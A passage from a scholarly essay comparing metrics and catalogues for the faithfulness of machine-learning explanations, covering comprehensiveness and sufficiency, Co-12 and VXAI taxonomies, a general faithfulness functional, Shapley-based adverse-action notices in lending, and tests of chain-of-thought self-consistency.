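The first bracket is the same for every rationale. The second measures how much the features in the rationale interact with the rest, and is zero if each group simply adds its own amount to the score. In a purely additive model, any gain in comprehensiveness comes with an equal fall in sufficiency, and the two metrics rank all rationales identically. In the example, the second bracket is 0 for {c} but −0.6 for {a}, because b duplicates a. In a real model, the difference between the two metrics depends on how much its features duplicate each other or work together.

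The definition of rank-non-equivalence is easy to satisfy, since one reversal is enough. Suppose one attribution ranks the features a, b, c and another ranks them c, a, b. When comprehensiveness is computed on the top feature alone, the second attribution scores higher, 0.4 to 0. When it is computed on the top two, the first scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4. So comprehensiveness at a cutoff of one is rank-non-equivalent to comprehensiveness at a cutoff of two. If every reversal marked a separate property, nearly every cutoff for a hundred-word film review could measure a different kind of faithfulness. I doubt that anyone wants that many, so a defender of this view needs a principle for sorting metrics into a manageable number of properties.

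### Twelve properties of a good explanation

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, proposed twelve properties of a good explanation, called Co-12 because each name begins with "co". They compiled the list by reading conceptual papers on explanation quality and grouping different terms for similar ideas, aiming to cover as many of the proposed properties as possible with minimal overlap. They then used the list to sort the evaluation methods in 361 papers published at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020.

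| Property | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the explanation is true to the model |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | Whether the explanation distinguishes this output from others that might have occurred |
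| Covariate complexity | Whether people can understand the features in the explanation and how they interact |
| Compactness | How short the explanation is |
| Composition | The format and organisation of the explanation |
| Confidence | Whether the explanation includes probabilities, and how accurate they are |
| Context | How relevant the explanation is to the user's needs |
| Coherence | Whether the explanation fits prior knowledge and beliefs, which others call plausibility |
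| Controllability | Whether the user can influence or correct the explanation |

Nauta and colleagues equate faithfulness with correctness, which they sum up as "nothing but the truth", and they describe completeness as "the whole truth". Completeness has two parts. *Reasoning-completeness* is how much of the model's internal workings the explanation describes, and *output-completeness* is how well the explanation accounts for the model's output. A heatmap that marks one relevant pixel may be correct but probably doesn't account for the output, while one that marks the whole image accounts for the output but probably gives the wrong importance scores.

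They file six kinds of test under correctness:

- Randomise the model's weights and check that the explanation changes.
- If the explanation is a working part of the model, as attention weights are, randomise the explanation and check that the output changes.
- Apply the explanation method to a transparent model whose reasoning is known.
- Build a dataset that should force the model to rely on a particular feature, then check that the explanation identifies it.
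- Delete one feature at a time and correlate the change in output with the importance scores (*single deletion*).
- Delete features cumulatively in order of importance, or add them in that order (*incremental deletion*).

Another four go under output-completeness:

- Keep only the features in the explanation and check that the decision stays the same (the *preservation check*).
- Delete all of those features at once and check that the decision changes (the *deletion check*).
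- If the explanation can make predictions itself, as a small decision tree can, measure how often it agrees with the model (*fidelity*).
- Measure how accurately such an explanation predicts the right answers.

By these descriptions, sufficiency is a preservation check and comprehensiveness is a deletion check. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both as measures of faithfulness, but Co-12 does not count either as a test of correctness. Some researchers now follow Co-12 on this point. For example, *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on time-series classification, uses preservation and deletion checks to score output-completeness.

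The split between correctness and completeness doesn't explain the reversal between {a} and {c}, since both metrics measure output-completeness. Someone who takes that reversal as evidence of two properties also needs to divide completeness itself, separating features that are enough to produce the output from features that the output depends on.

### One curve, three properties

Incremental deletion is harder to classify, and Nauta and colleagues list three properties for it. A score that falls faster than it does under random deletion counts towards correctness. The explanation is output-complete if deleting all the important features changes the decision. The number of features one has to delete before the decision changes measures compactness.

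That last count is almost the same as decision flip, which Chan and colleagues treated as a faithfulness metric. On the film review, LIME ranked first on decision flip and last on sufficiency. Someone who thinks faithfulness is several properties can therefore interpret the two results consistently, as showing that LIME's explanation was more compact than the others but less complete.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that widely used perturbation metrics measure "a blend of correctness, compactness, and completeness". A steep deletion curve is therefore ambiguous. Nauta and colleagues note that judging a curve by its area or steepness assumes that a few features carry most of the importance. If a model relies equally on fifty words, even a perfectly correct ranking of those words will give a shallow curve.

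But a metric can mix several properties even if faithfulness is a single property. A maths exam full of long word problems partly measures reading, and we would usually call it a flawed measure of mathematical ability rather than say that mathematical ability includes reading. Baer and colleagues seem to think of correctness this way. They compare perturbation metrics with metrics that measure how far a heatmap overlaps a region where the experimenter planted the evidence. They say that both kinds are meant to measure one underlying construct, that neither measures it directly, and that the two can disagree about the same explanation. Their position is much closer to the error view, though they accept that the metrics are mixtures.

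### Outputs and reasoning

Nauta and colleagues distinguish most firmly between matching a model's outputs (fidelity) and matching its reasoning (correctness). They insist that fidelity does not measure correctness, although some papers present it as if it did. They cite a proof that, for any classifier, one can build another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps.

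This is a good argument for keeping the two apart, but it also applies to some of the tests that they file under correctness. Single and incremental deletion also compare only outputs, but on altered inputs. If two models gave the same output for every possible input, including the altered ones, a given explanation would get the same deletion scores for both, however differently they worked inside. So if matching outputs can't establish correctness, deletion can't fully establish it either. It can only rule out explanations that get the model's behaviour wrong.

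Shanklin and colleagues consider a similar division. One person might call an explanation faithful when the model's internal computation runs through it, while another might call it faithful when removing what it names lowers the model's score. They would have rival ideas of faithfulness, much as people have rival ideas of fairness. Shanklin and colleagues don't think this explains the disagreements among the eight metrics they analyse, because all eight judge an explanation by the model's scores on original and altered inputs. They attribute those disagreements to choices that a shared but incomplete requirement leaves open. Their argument covers only those eight metrics, so tests of a model's internals could still measure a second property.

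### The same metrics in three catalogues

If the literature contained a few natural kinds of faithfulness, independent reviewers should find roughly the same ones. Two other reviews make it possible to check this.

In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues found 362 sources that introduced an evaluation metric or a variant of one, and merged the metrics into 41 groups according to how they work. They sort these groups under seven properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Eighteen groups count fully towards fidelity and three more count partly.

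They knew Nauta and colleagues' Co-12 but merged its correctness and completeness into one property, fidelity, because they wanted properties that were as independent as possible. They accept that the two differ in principle. A heatmap can show only one of several relevant features, or it can show all of them along with some irrelevant ones. But they see both heatmaps as misrepresenting the model, and they think the two properties are too closely connected in practice to evaluate separately.

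Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, compared mathematical formulas and reduced the twelve properties to four. *Robustness* is how much an explanation changes when the input or the model changes. *Complexity* is how much effort people need to understand the explanation. *Homogeneity* is whether a property such as faithfulness is equally good for different groups, such as men and women. The fourth is *faithfulness*, which they divide by the mistakes a metric is meant to detect. A false positive is a feature that the explanation presents as important when it isn't, and a false negative is an important feature that the explanation leaves out.

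The kind of mistake in an explanation matters in practice. A false positive may lead a rejected loan applicant to spend months changing something that didn't affect the decision. A scientist who studies a model of protein interactions can use expert knowledge to discard false positives, but may never learn about an interaction that the explanation missed. Two explanations with the same number of mistakes could therefore differ greatly in value to these two people.

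| Metric or test | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Output-completeness | Fidelity | Faithfulness (false positives) |
| Sufficiency | Output-completeness | Fidelity | Faithfulness (false negatives) |
| Deletion curve | Correctness, output-completeness and compactness | Fidelity | Faithfulness (false positives) |
| Faithfulness correlation, one feature at a time | Correctness | Fidelity | Faithfulness (both kinds of mistake) |
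| Infidelity | No entry of that name | Fidelity | Faithfulness (approximating the model) |
| Agreement between a simple imitation model and the original | Output-completeness | Fidelity | Faithfulness (approximating the model) |
| Randomising the model's weights | Correctness | Fidelity | Robustness |
| Retraining the model on random labels | Contrastivity | Fidelity | Robustness |

(Where a review does not list a metric under its usual name, the table goes by the description of the test.)

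The reviewers agree that most of these metrics concern whether an explanation is true to the model, but they disagree about how to group them. Two of the catalogues put comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the same category, and the third separates them. Retraining on random labels appears under three different properties. This test involves training a copy of the model on data with scrambled labels and checking that the explanations change. Nauta and colleagues see it as a test of whether explanations discriminate between targets. Subhash and colleagues put it with robustness because its formula, like the others there, measures the distance between two explanations, although a large distance is a good result in this test and a bad one for most robustness metrics.

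The shared vocabulary hides more differences. "Completeness" has at least three meanings in these works:

- For Nauta and colleagues, it is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers.
- For explanations made of concepts, one metric called completeness measures how much of the model's accuracy the concepts alone can recover. Subhash and colleagues rename it concept-faithfulness and file it under false negatives.
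- For attributions, completeness can mean that the importance scores add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for a baseline input.

An attribution can meet the last of these requirements and still be far from a full account of the model. In the three-feature model, with an empty input as the baseline, an attribution of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 adds up to 1, as this kind of completeness requires. So does an attribution that gives c all the credit. DFKI, the German research centre where the reviewers work, groups this form of completeness with infidelity and faithfulness correlation in the online version of the VXAI catalogue.

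"Fidelity" has a similar problem. Nauta and colleagues use it to mean agreement between outputs, which they distinguish from correctness, while Dembinsky and colleagues include correctness in it. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the literature uses both "fidelity" and "completeness" as synonyms for faithfulness. A paper that reports good fidelity could therefore be making any of several claims, which gives some support to the view that one name covers several properties.

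### How much a category can establish

A catalogue records what researchers think a metric measures. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that a tick in their table means that one can use a test to evaluate a property and that at least one paper did. Dembinsky and colleagues grouped metrics by shared goals, methods or assumptions. These are sensible ways to organise a literature, but the categories depend on earlier judgements about what each metric measures.

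The judgement can be hard to make even from a formula. Subhash and colleagues describe a metric called *monotonic decrease*, which correlates each feature's importance with the model's score after that feature is removed, and reverses the sign. They say that it tests for false positives. They place faithfulness correlation among the metrics that check for both kinds of mistake. But if one removes a single feature at a time, the two are the same metric:

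$$-\operatorname*{corr}_{i}\big(\phi_i,\; s(x^{\setminus \{i\}})\big) = \operatorname*{corr}_{i}\big(\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus \{i\}})\big).$$

The score for the full input, $s(x)$, is the same for every feature, so subtracting from it only flips the sign of the correlation.

It isn't obvious that comprehensiveness detects false positives, either. Suppose we add a fourth feature, d, to the three-feature model, and d has no effect on the output. The rationale {c, d} contains a false positive, but its comprehensiveness is 0.4, the same as that of {c}. Leaving out a relevant feature can change the score much more, since {a} scores 0 and {a, b} scores 0.6. Comprehensiveness penalises an irrelevant feature only indirectly, when the length of the rationale is fixed and d takes the place of a feature that would have raised the score. In this example, at least, one could argue for swapping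 the labels.

The catalogues also lack the data that would show whether an explanation can have one of their properties without the others. To learn whether correct explanations also tend to be complete, for example, someone has to measure both properties on the same explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues did no empirical benchmarking and left the question of when metrics agree or contradict each other to future work. The papers that Nauta and colleagues surveyed provide little of this data, because most of those that introduced an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively measured only one or two of the twelve properties.

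Two properties can differ in meaning and still be almost perfectly correlated. The lengths of a person's left and right legs are different quantities, but for most purposes measuring one is enough. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency might be similar. If the effects of features in real models mostly add up, with little redundancy, the two metrics will rank explanations in nearly the same order, and the distinction would matter little to anyone choosing an explanation method. Checking this requires measuring how the scores correlate, because it can't be determined from the definitions alone.

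A defender of this view can fairly answer that two metrics can correlate on average and still disagree in individual cases, and that those cases matter even if they are rare. Suppose a lender's model uses both an applicant's stated salary and their monthly bank deposits, and either one is enough for it to classify the income as "too low". An explanation that names only the salary does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. An applicant who corrects a mistake in the salary figure and applies again will get the same result, because the deposits still count against them.

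## The view that faithfulness is one requirement that each use must complete

An explanation that names only the salary in that case is accurate if it means that the stated salary was enough to make the income "too low", but wrong if it means that a higher salary would have changed the result. Naming the salary doesn't settle which is meant. Shanklin and colleagues base their view of faithfulness on this ambiguity. They hold that faithfulness has one requirement, that an explanation be accurate about the model's behaviour. But nobody can apply that requirement without knowing what the explanation means, which depends on what it is for.

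The accuracy of a map similarly depends on its use. The London Underground map is accurate for a passenger who needs to know where to change trains, but inaccurate for one who wants to judge the walking distance between two stations. We wouldn't normally say that "accurate" has two meanings here, or that one of the passengers is measuring accuracy badly.

An attribution is even more open to interpretation than a rationale. Readers can treat it as a prediction of how far the score will move when each feature changes, as a ranking of the features, or only as a selection of the top few.

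### Three choices in every metric

To show where existing metrics make these choices, Shanklin and colleagues wrote a general formula called the *faithfulness functional*. It scores an explanation $e$ of the model's output for an input $x$ in three steps:

1. Choose what to compare. A distribution $\nu$ generates comparisons, and each comparison $\omega$ supplies an altered input $x'$, such as the original text with one word deleted.
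2. Assess each response. A rule $\ell$ looks at the model's scores $s(x)$ and $s(x')$ and gives the explanation a mark, which is higher if the response favours the explanation.
3. Combine the marks. An aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$, usually the average, turns them into a single number.

In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu_{x,e}}\big[\ell_{x,e}(\omega;s)\big],$$

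where $\Sigma$, the *specification*, stands for the three choices together.

For infidelity, the comparisons are random perturbations $I$, with $x' = x - I$. The mark is

$$\ell = -\big(s(x)-s(x')-\phi^{\top}(x-x')\big)^2,$$

and the aggregation rule is the average. The minus sign is there because low infidelity is good. In the four-feature toy model from earlier, each perturbation removes one feature. The attribution 2, 4, 3, 1 predicts that the score will drop by those amounts, but the actual drops are 12, 3, 2 and 1. The marks are therefore −100, −1, −1 and 0, and their average is −25.5, which is the infidelity of 25.5 with its sign reversed.

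Comprehensiveness needs only one comparison, between the input $x$ and the input without the rationale, $x'$, so there is nothing to average and the mark is $s(x)-s(x')$. The top two features of the same attribution are 2 and 3. Removing them lowers the model's score from 20 to 5, so the mark is 20 − 5 = 15.

Infidelity and comprehensiveness use the explanation differently. Infidelity tests every attribution on the same perturbations, checking how accurately it predicts the size of the resulting drops in the model's output. Comprehensiveness uses the explanation only to choose which features to delete, so it tests whether the model needs those features.

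A formula this general could fit almost anything, so Shanklin and colleagues restrict it. The choice of altered inputs can't depend on further queries to the model. Each mark can depend on the model only through $s(x)$ and $s(x')$. Where the marks are single numbers, raising one must never lower the total. The explanation must affect either the comparisons or the marks. A rebuilt metric must also rank every pair of explanations as the original does. Eight metrics meet these conditions and fall into three groups.

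| Group | What has to be true for a good score | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The importance scores predict the changes in the model's score, or at least track them | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the features that the explanation names moves the model's score | Comprehensiveness, deletion curve (AOPC), prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | The named features support a high score by themselves, or disturbing the other features leaves the score unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion curve, prediction gap on unimportant features |

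(The two prediction gaps add random noise to features and record the size of the change in the score. The insertion curve starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in order of claimed importance.)

Metrics in the same group can differ. Only a fall in the score improves comprehensiveness, whereas a rise improves the prediction gap on important features just as much as a fall does. Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve use the same marks and averaging, and differ only in which deletions are tested.

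### Where the disagreement comes from

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement between metrics, and each calls for a different response.

- *Rival concepts.* People may disagree about what faithfulness is. They would then have to argue about which facts about a model an explanation must match.
- *Different specifications.* People may share a general concept but make it precise in different ways for different settings. The task is then to justify a version for a particular use.
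- *Different indicators.* This is the error view. People agree on exactly what to measure, and can check whether their procedures converge.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight metrics differ mostly in specification. All eight rely on the same kind of fact, the model's scores, and this counts against the view that they measure rival concepts. If the metrics were indicators of one quantity, the researchers would expect each to approximate a shared set of comparisons in its own way. Instead, the metrics use different comparisons by definition, and each rebuilt version reproduces its source's rankings exactly. A further argument, which doesn't depend on the formulas, is that accuracy is always the accuracy of some claim. Since neither a rationale nor an attribution specifies which claim to test, different people will test different ones.

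The case against rival concepts is weaker than it looks, because the functional allows only metrics that rely on those scores. The argument from accuracy is sounder, since it would apply even if every metric had a different design.

### Two precedents

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete". They were studying *select-predict* models, in which one component selects words from a text and another predicts the answer from those words alone. Researchers accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second component received nothing else.

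But the selector can convey its own decision through its choice of which words to highlight. It might highlight the beginning of a positive review and the end of a negative one, so that the predictor could ignore the words and go by their position. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's answer from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On film reviews, it was right 69 percent of the time for one select-predict method and 54 percent for another, where chance is 50 percent. They acknowledge that this shows only that the predictors could have used the positions, not that they did.

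In another of their examples, a selector classifies a film review as negative because of the word "Iran", but passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which then also classifies the review as negative. Although the predictor saw only "disappointed", a reader will get the wrong idea of why the review was classified as negative.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that one has to know how readers interpret a highlight. Readers could take it as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision based on the full text. Select-predict models guarantee neither. Jacovi and Goldberg propose an alternative in which the predictor first makes a decision from the full text, and the selector then looks for words that, on their own, lead the predictor to the same decision. Such words are evidence by construction,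 and the check amounts to a pass-or-fail version of sufficiency.

They add that different uses, such as disputing a decision, debugging a model or taking its advice, may call for different readings. But they complete the requirement by specifying how people will actually understand the explanation, while Shanklin and colleagues ask what would justify attributing a claim to it. The two can differ. For example, an applicant may well read a refusal letter as a list of things to fix, even if the law requires only a list of what counted against them.

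The other precedent concerns graph neural networks, which process graphs of nodes and edges, such as molecules, and whose explanations are parts of those graphs. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) fitted seven existing metrics into one template, whose two parameters are which changes to the graph to try and how to measure the resulting change in the output. Sufficiency is the average change in the output when the rest of the graph changes, and necessity is the average change when the explanation changes.

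They prove that, for some models and graphs, using a different set of changes can move an explanation's score across the whole range of the measure. How one measures the change in the output often matters less. An explanation that is perfectly sufficient under one proper measure of distance between the output probabilities is perfectly sufficient under any other. In an experiment with three models, switching between two sets of changes reversed the order of the top two models, whose scores went from 81 and 78 to 82 and 84. These gaps are no larger than the variation over five runs, so the reversal is only weak evidence that the choice matters in practice.

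Azzolin and colleagues also show how a task can help to set a parameter. Common necessity metrics delete either the whole explanation or a random selection of its edges, each with the same probability. An explanation can therefore include any number of irrelevant edges without lowering its score. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges, set as a proportion of the average graph size in the dataset. If only one edge matters and the metric deletes one, a two-edge explanation loses the relevant edge half the time and a ten-edge explanation loses it a tenth of the time. When they enlarged explanations from the top 30 percent of edges to the top 90 percent, the new necessity score fell from 54 to 34, while an older one rose from 18 to 21.

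The template also shows that someone has to decide how strictly to require faithfulness. In networks where every node and edge within reach affects the output, the only perfectly faithful explanation is that entire region of the graph. This explanation is uninformative because it would be the same whatever the network had learned.

This work supports the idea that a faithfulness score means little without its parameters, but the fixed number of deletions is not quite a specification in Shanklin and colleagues' sense, because it depends on the size of the graphs and not on how the explanation will be used. It is meant to catch a fault that the older metrics missed. Some other disagreements between metrics may also arise because one metric is worse. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, found that graph networks designed to explain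 themselves can give explanations unrelated to how they infer labels. No intended use could justify a metric giving such an explanation a high score.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices that American lenders send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rules don't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but they give two example methods, which compare the applicant either with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or with all applicants.

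Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions in these notices. The notices should also show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their application or correct errors in it.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way of choosing the reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The method compares the declined applicant $x^D$ with an approved reference applicant $x^A$ and divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors. The risk score $f$ is the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds that the applicant won't repay). With two factors, the share of factor 1 is

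$$E_1=\tfrac12\Big\{\big[f(x_1^D,x_2^D)-f(x_1^A,x_2^D)\big]+\big[f(x_1^D,x_2^A)-f(x_1^A,x_2^A)\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the effect of switching factor 1 between the two applicants' values, averaged over the two possible values of the other factor. With more factors, the method averages over every order of switching them. The results are a form of Shapley values, and the notice lists the factors with the largest Shapley values.

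Nair and colleagues don't present this as a faithfulness metric, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it implies one. Let $N$ be a notice that names $k$ of the $m$ factors, and $G$ a group of factors whose values one replaces with the reference applicant's. The implied score is

$$\text{Faith}(N)=\operatorname*{corr}_{G\sim\kappa}\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus G}),\;\frac{|N\cap G|}{k}\right),\qquad \kappa(G)\propto\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|G|}\,|G|\,(m-|G|)}.$$

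A notice scores well if the risk score falls furthest when the replaced group contains many of the factors the notice names. The weights $\kappa$ are largest for groups that contain very few of the factors or nearly all of them. The proof writes each factor's Shapley value as a constant plus a positive multiple of the weighted average fall in risk across the groups that contain it. The correlation therefore ranks notices of a given length in the same order as the average Shapley value of the factors they name. The bank's procedure always picks the most faithful notice by this measure, which is closely related to faithfulness correlation. This doesn't settle whether the measure is right for a refusal notice.

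Nair and colleagues list several options for the reference applicant, including very favourable values, the median, and the point nearest to the applicant at which the model would approve the loan, and say that "any reference point will work". The arithmetic works with any of them, but the choice can change the main reason for refusal. Suppose the log-odds of default rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of the credit limit in use and fall by 0.3 for each year of credit history. An applicant uses 90 percent of the limit and has a two-year history. If the reference applicant just qualifies, at 50 percent and four years, credit use adds 2.0 to the log-odds and history adds 0.6. If the reference applicant is at 30 percent and twenty years, credit use adds 3.0 and history adds 5.4, so the main reason becomes the short history.

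Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the pass mark suits this setting. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, one of the two official examples uses applicants near the pass mark, and applicants who want to improve need to know what separates them from approval. The bank's illustration uses a more favourable profile, the 75th percentile of each factor. The legal part of this argument is the weakest, because the other official example uses the average of all applicants, so the rules allow a reference near the pass mark but don't require one. Nair and colleagues also see difficulties with using the nearest approvable point as the reference, since lenders only estimate the boundary from data and would have to justify a different reference to each customer.

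The setting is less helpful for factors that act jointly. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds after correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
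| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice. This counts against the Shapley ranking if the notice is meant to help people find errors. An advantage of the ranking is that it divides the 4 points between the two factors, which avoids counting the points twice.

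Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution either. If the model applied the 4-point penalty when either factor was bad, and both were, correcting only one would change nothing. The notice would then omit both factors, much as in the case of the applicant whose salary and deposits each made the income "too low". Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open and leave the assessment and aggregation rules for later work.

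*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Shapley values in lending. The values add up to the exact difference between two applicants, but this doesn't show that the lender chose the right reference, or which field a notice should name when a factor combines several. A large share for revolving credit, for example, could come from a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

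### Could different formulas still measure one thing?

The present author objects to one step in Shanklin and colleagues' argument, because a difference in formulas can't by itself rule out a shared construct. They reject the idea that the metrics are indicators of one quantity because each metric defines a different quantity. But two intelligence tests with different questions also record different quantities, and both may still reflect one ability. Shanklin and colleagues treat indicators as procedures that approximate a shared set of comparisons. That description fits two ways of sampling subsets for faithfulness correlation, but it doesn't fit a clinician's rating and a pulse reading, which have no formula in common and could both reflect anxiety.

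The best reply is to ask what the shared construct would be. People's abilities exist before anyone writes a test, and they help to cause people's answers. Nothing similar needs to lie behind a faithfulness score, because the model, the input, the explanation and the formula determine it completely. When one attribution in the four-feature model came first on infidelity and last on sufficiency, neither result was a mistake that better measurement could correct. Anyone who proposed overall closeness to what the model did as the shared construct would have to specify how much the effects of single features should count relative to joint effects.

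The reply is convincing for any one pair of explanations, but it doesn't show what happens across thousands of explanations of real models. A poor explanation method may get nearly everything wrong and a good one nearly everything right. Scores on very different metrics would then rise and fall together, and it would be reasonable to speak of a common quality, much as people call a map good without saying what for. We can't tell from the formulas whether this happens.

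### One verdict or several scores

This view and the view that faithfulness is several properties can recommend the same metrics, but they lead to different reports. Someone who thinks faithfulness is several properties would publish a notice's sufficiency and comprehensiveness side by side and let readers weigh them. Shanklin and colleagues would have the lender or auditor first decide what the notice claims and defend that decision. If the notice is supposed to tell people what to correct, a good sufficiency score does not make up for a bad result on a test of whether it does so.

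Specifications also avoid the need for a separate property for every cutoff. Measuring comprehensiveness on the top two words is a different comparison from measuring it on the top three, and a researcher has to justify the number, but the two need not be different kinds of faithfulness. However, general rankings of explanation methods lose much of their meaning, since a method could be the most faithful for debugging and a poor choice for refusal notices.

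Letting the use decide also makes abuse possible. A bank could try many specifications and publish the one that makes its explanations look best, and Azzolin and colleagues warn about providers who manipulate a metric's parameters and keep them secret. Publishing the specification and the reasons for it would make this harder. But the reasons may not settle every choice. For factors that act jointly, one purpose of the notice counted against the Shapley ranking, but there was no rule to replace it. An auditor in that position might have to report the results of both rankings, as someone who believes in several properties would have done from the start.

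## The view that the tests measure something other than faithfulness

The views described so far all assume that the metrics measure some kind of faithfulness, which sceptics doubt. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A test can therefore fail in two ways. A bathroom scale fails as a test of anxiety because anxiety exists but doesn't affect the reading, while a test of astrological energy fails because there is no such thing. Most published scepticism about faithfulness metrics is about whether faithfulness affects the scores, not whether it exists.

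### Comparing outputs with outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the usual tests of written explanations measure only *self-consistency*, which is whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Written explanations include chains of thought and justifications that a model writes after its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank accept Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which a faithful explanation accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. But the tests check only how an edit changes the answer, not how the model computed it.

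Proponents of this view consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A language model might produce its answers with one set of parameters and its explanations with another. The answers and explanations could agree even though the explanations don't describe how the model reached the answers. A passing result is also provisional, because the next edit to the input might expose a contradiction.

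They compared the tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1 to 65 percent across the tests. The 65 percent is for explanations written after the answer and the 1 percent is for chains of thought, so the tests didn't all score the same texts. The range is nearly as wide for chains of thought alone, as the table shows.

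| Chains of thought that count as faithful on e-SNLI (%) | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Filler | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding a mistake | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |

GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly reacted to the edits, so it scored 0 on the tests where a changed answer counts as faithful and 100 on the others. That fits the claim that the tests measure reactions to edits. But the disagreements between tests can't show that none of them measures faithfulness. The tests would also disagree if they measured one property noisily or several properties exactly. Some of the variation is certainly noise. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on another task, the results of the existing tests varied considerably because the models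 wrote different explanations each time.

The strength of the argument also depends on what an explanation claims. Suppose a lender's explanation says that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned more. Raising the income and running the model again would settle whether this is true, regardless of how the model works internally. Comparing outputs is not enough only when the explanation describes a process, for example that the model first worked out the applicant's debts and then compared them with the income. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural from explanatory faithfulness along these lines, much as Nauta and colleagues separate fidelity from correctness. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for chains of thought, which read like a sequence of steps, and much weaker for attributions.

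### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, checks whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input:

1. Mask random subsets of the input tokens, and use the changes in the answer's probability to estimate each token's Shapley value.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation.
3. Rescale each set of values so that their absolute sizes add up to 1, then average over the explanation's tokens.
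4. Compare the two resulting lists.

If $a_j$ and $e_j$ are the contributions of input token $j$ to the answer and to the explanation,

$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the two lists are proportional and −1 if they are exact opposites. If three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the score is 0.46.

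CC-SHAP ignores what the explanation says. If a model refuses a loan because the salary is too low and then writes that the salary was too high, the decision and the explanation may depend on the same word, and the score could be close to 1. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, though they think it gets closer to the model's inner workings. Their chain-of-thought scores ranged from −0.37 to 0.35, and the highest was for GPT-2 on a two-way choice task where its accuracy was 49 percent. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments on diagnosticity, CC-SHAP was not consistently better than the corruption tests.

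The Shapley-value measure doesn't need specially written edits, but its masking still produces unnatural inputs. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, therefore replace the Shapley values with *activation patching*. They change a few words of the question so that the correct answer changes, copy one internal state from the original run into the new run, and record how much of the original output's probability this restores. They repeat this for each layer and token position to produce one map for the answer and another for the explanation. The score is the similarity between the two maps.

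Switching from CC-SHAP to activation patching changes the results a great deal. On commonsense questions, CC-SHAP gave the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 2 a score of 89 out of 100 and the 27-billion version only 15. With activation patching, they scored 39 and 37. Patching does test the model's internal states, but a false explanation can still draw on the same states as the answer.

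### Erasing the knowledge behind a step

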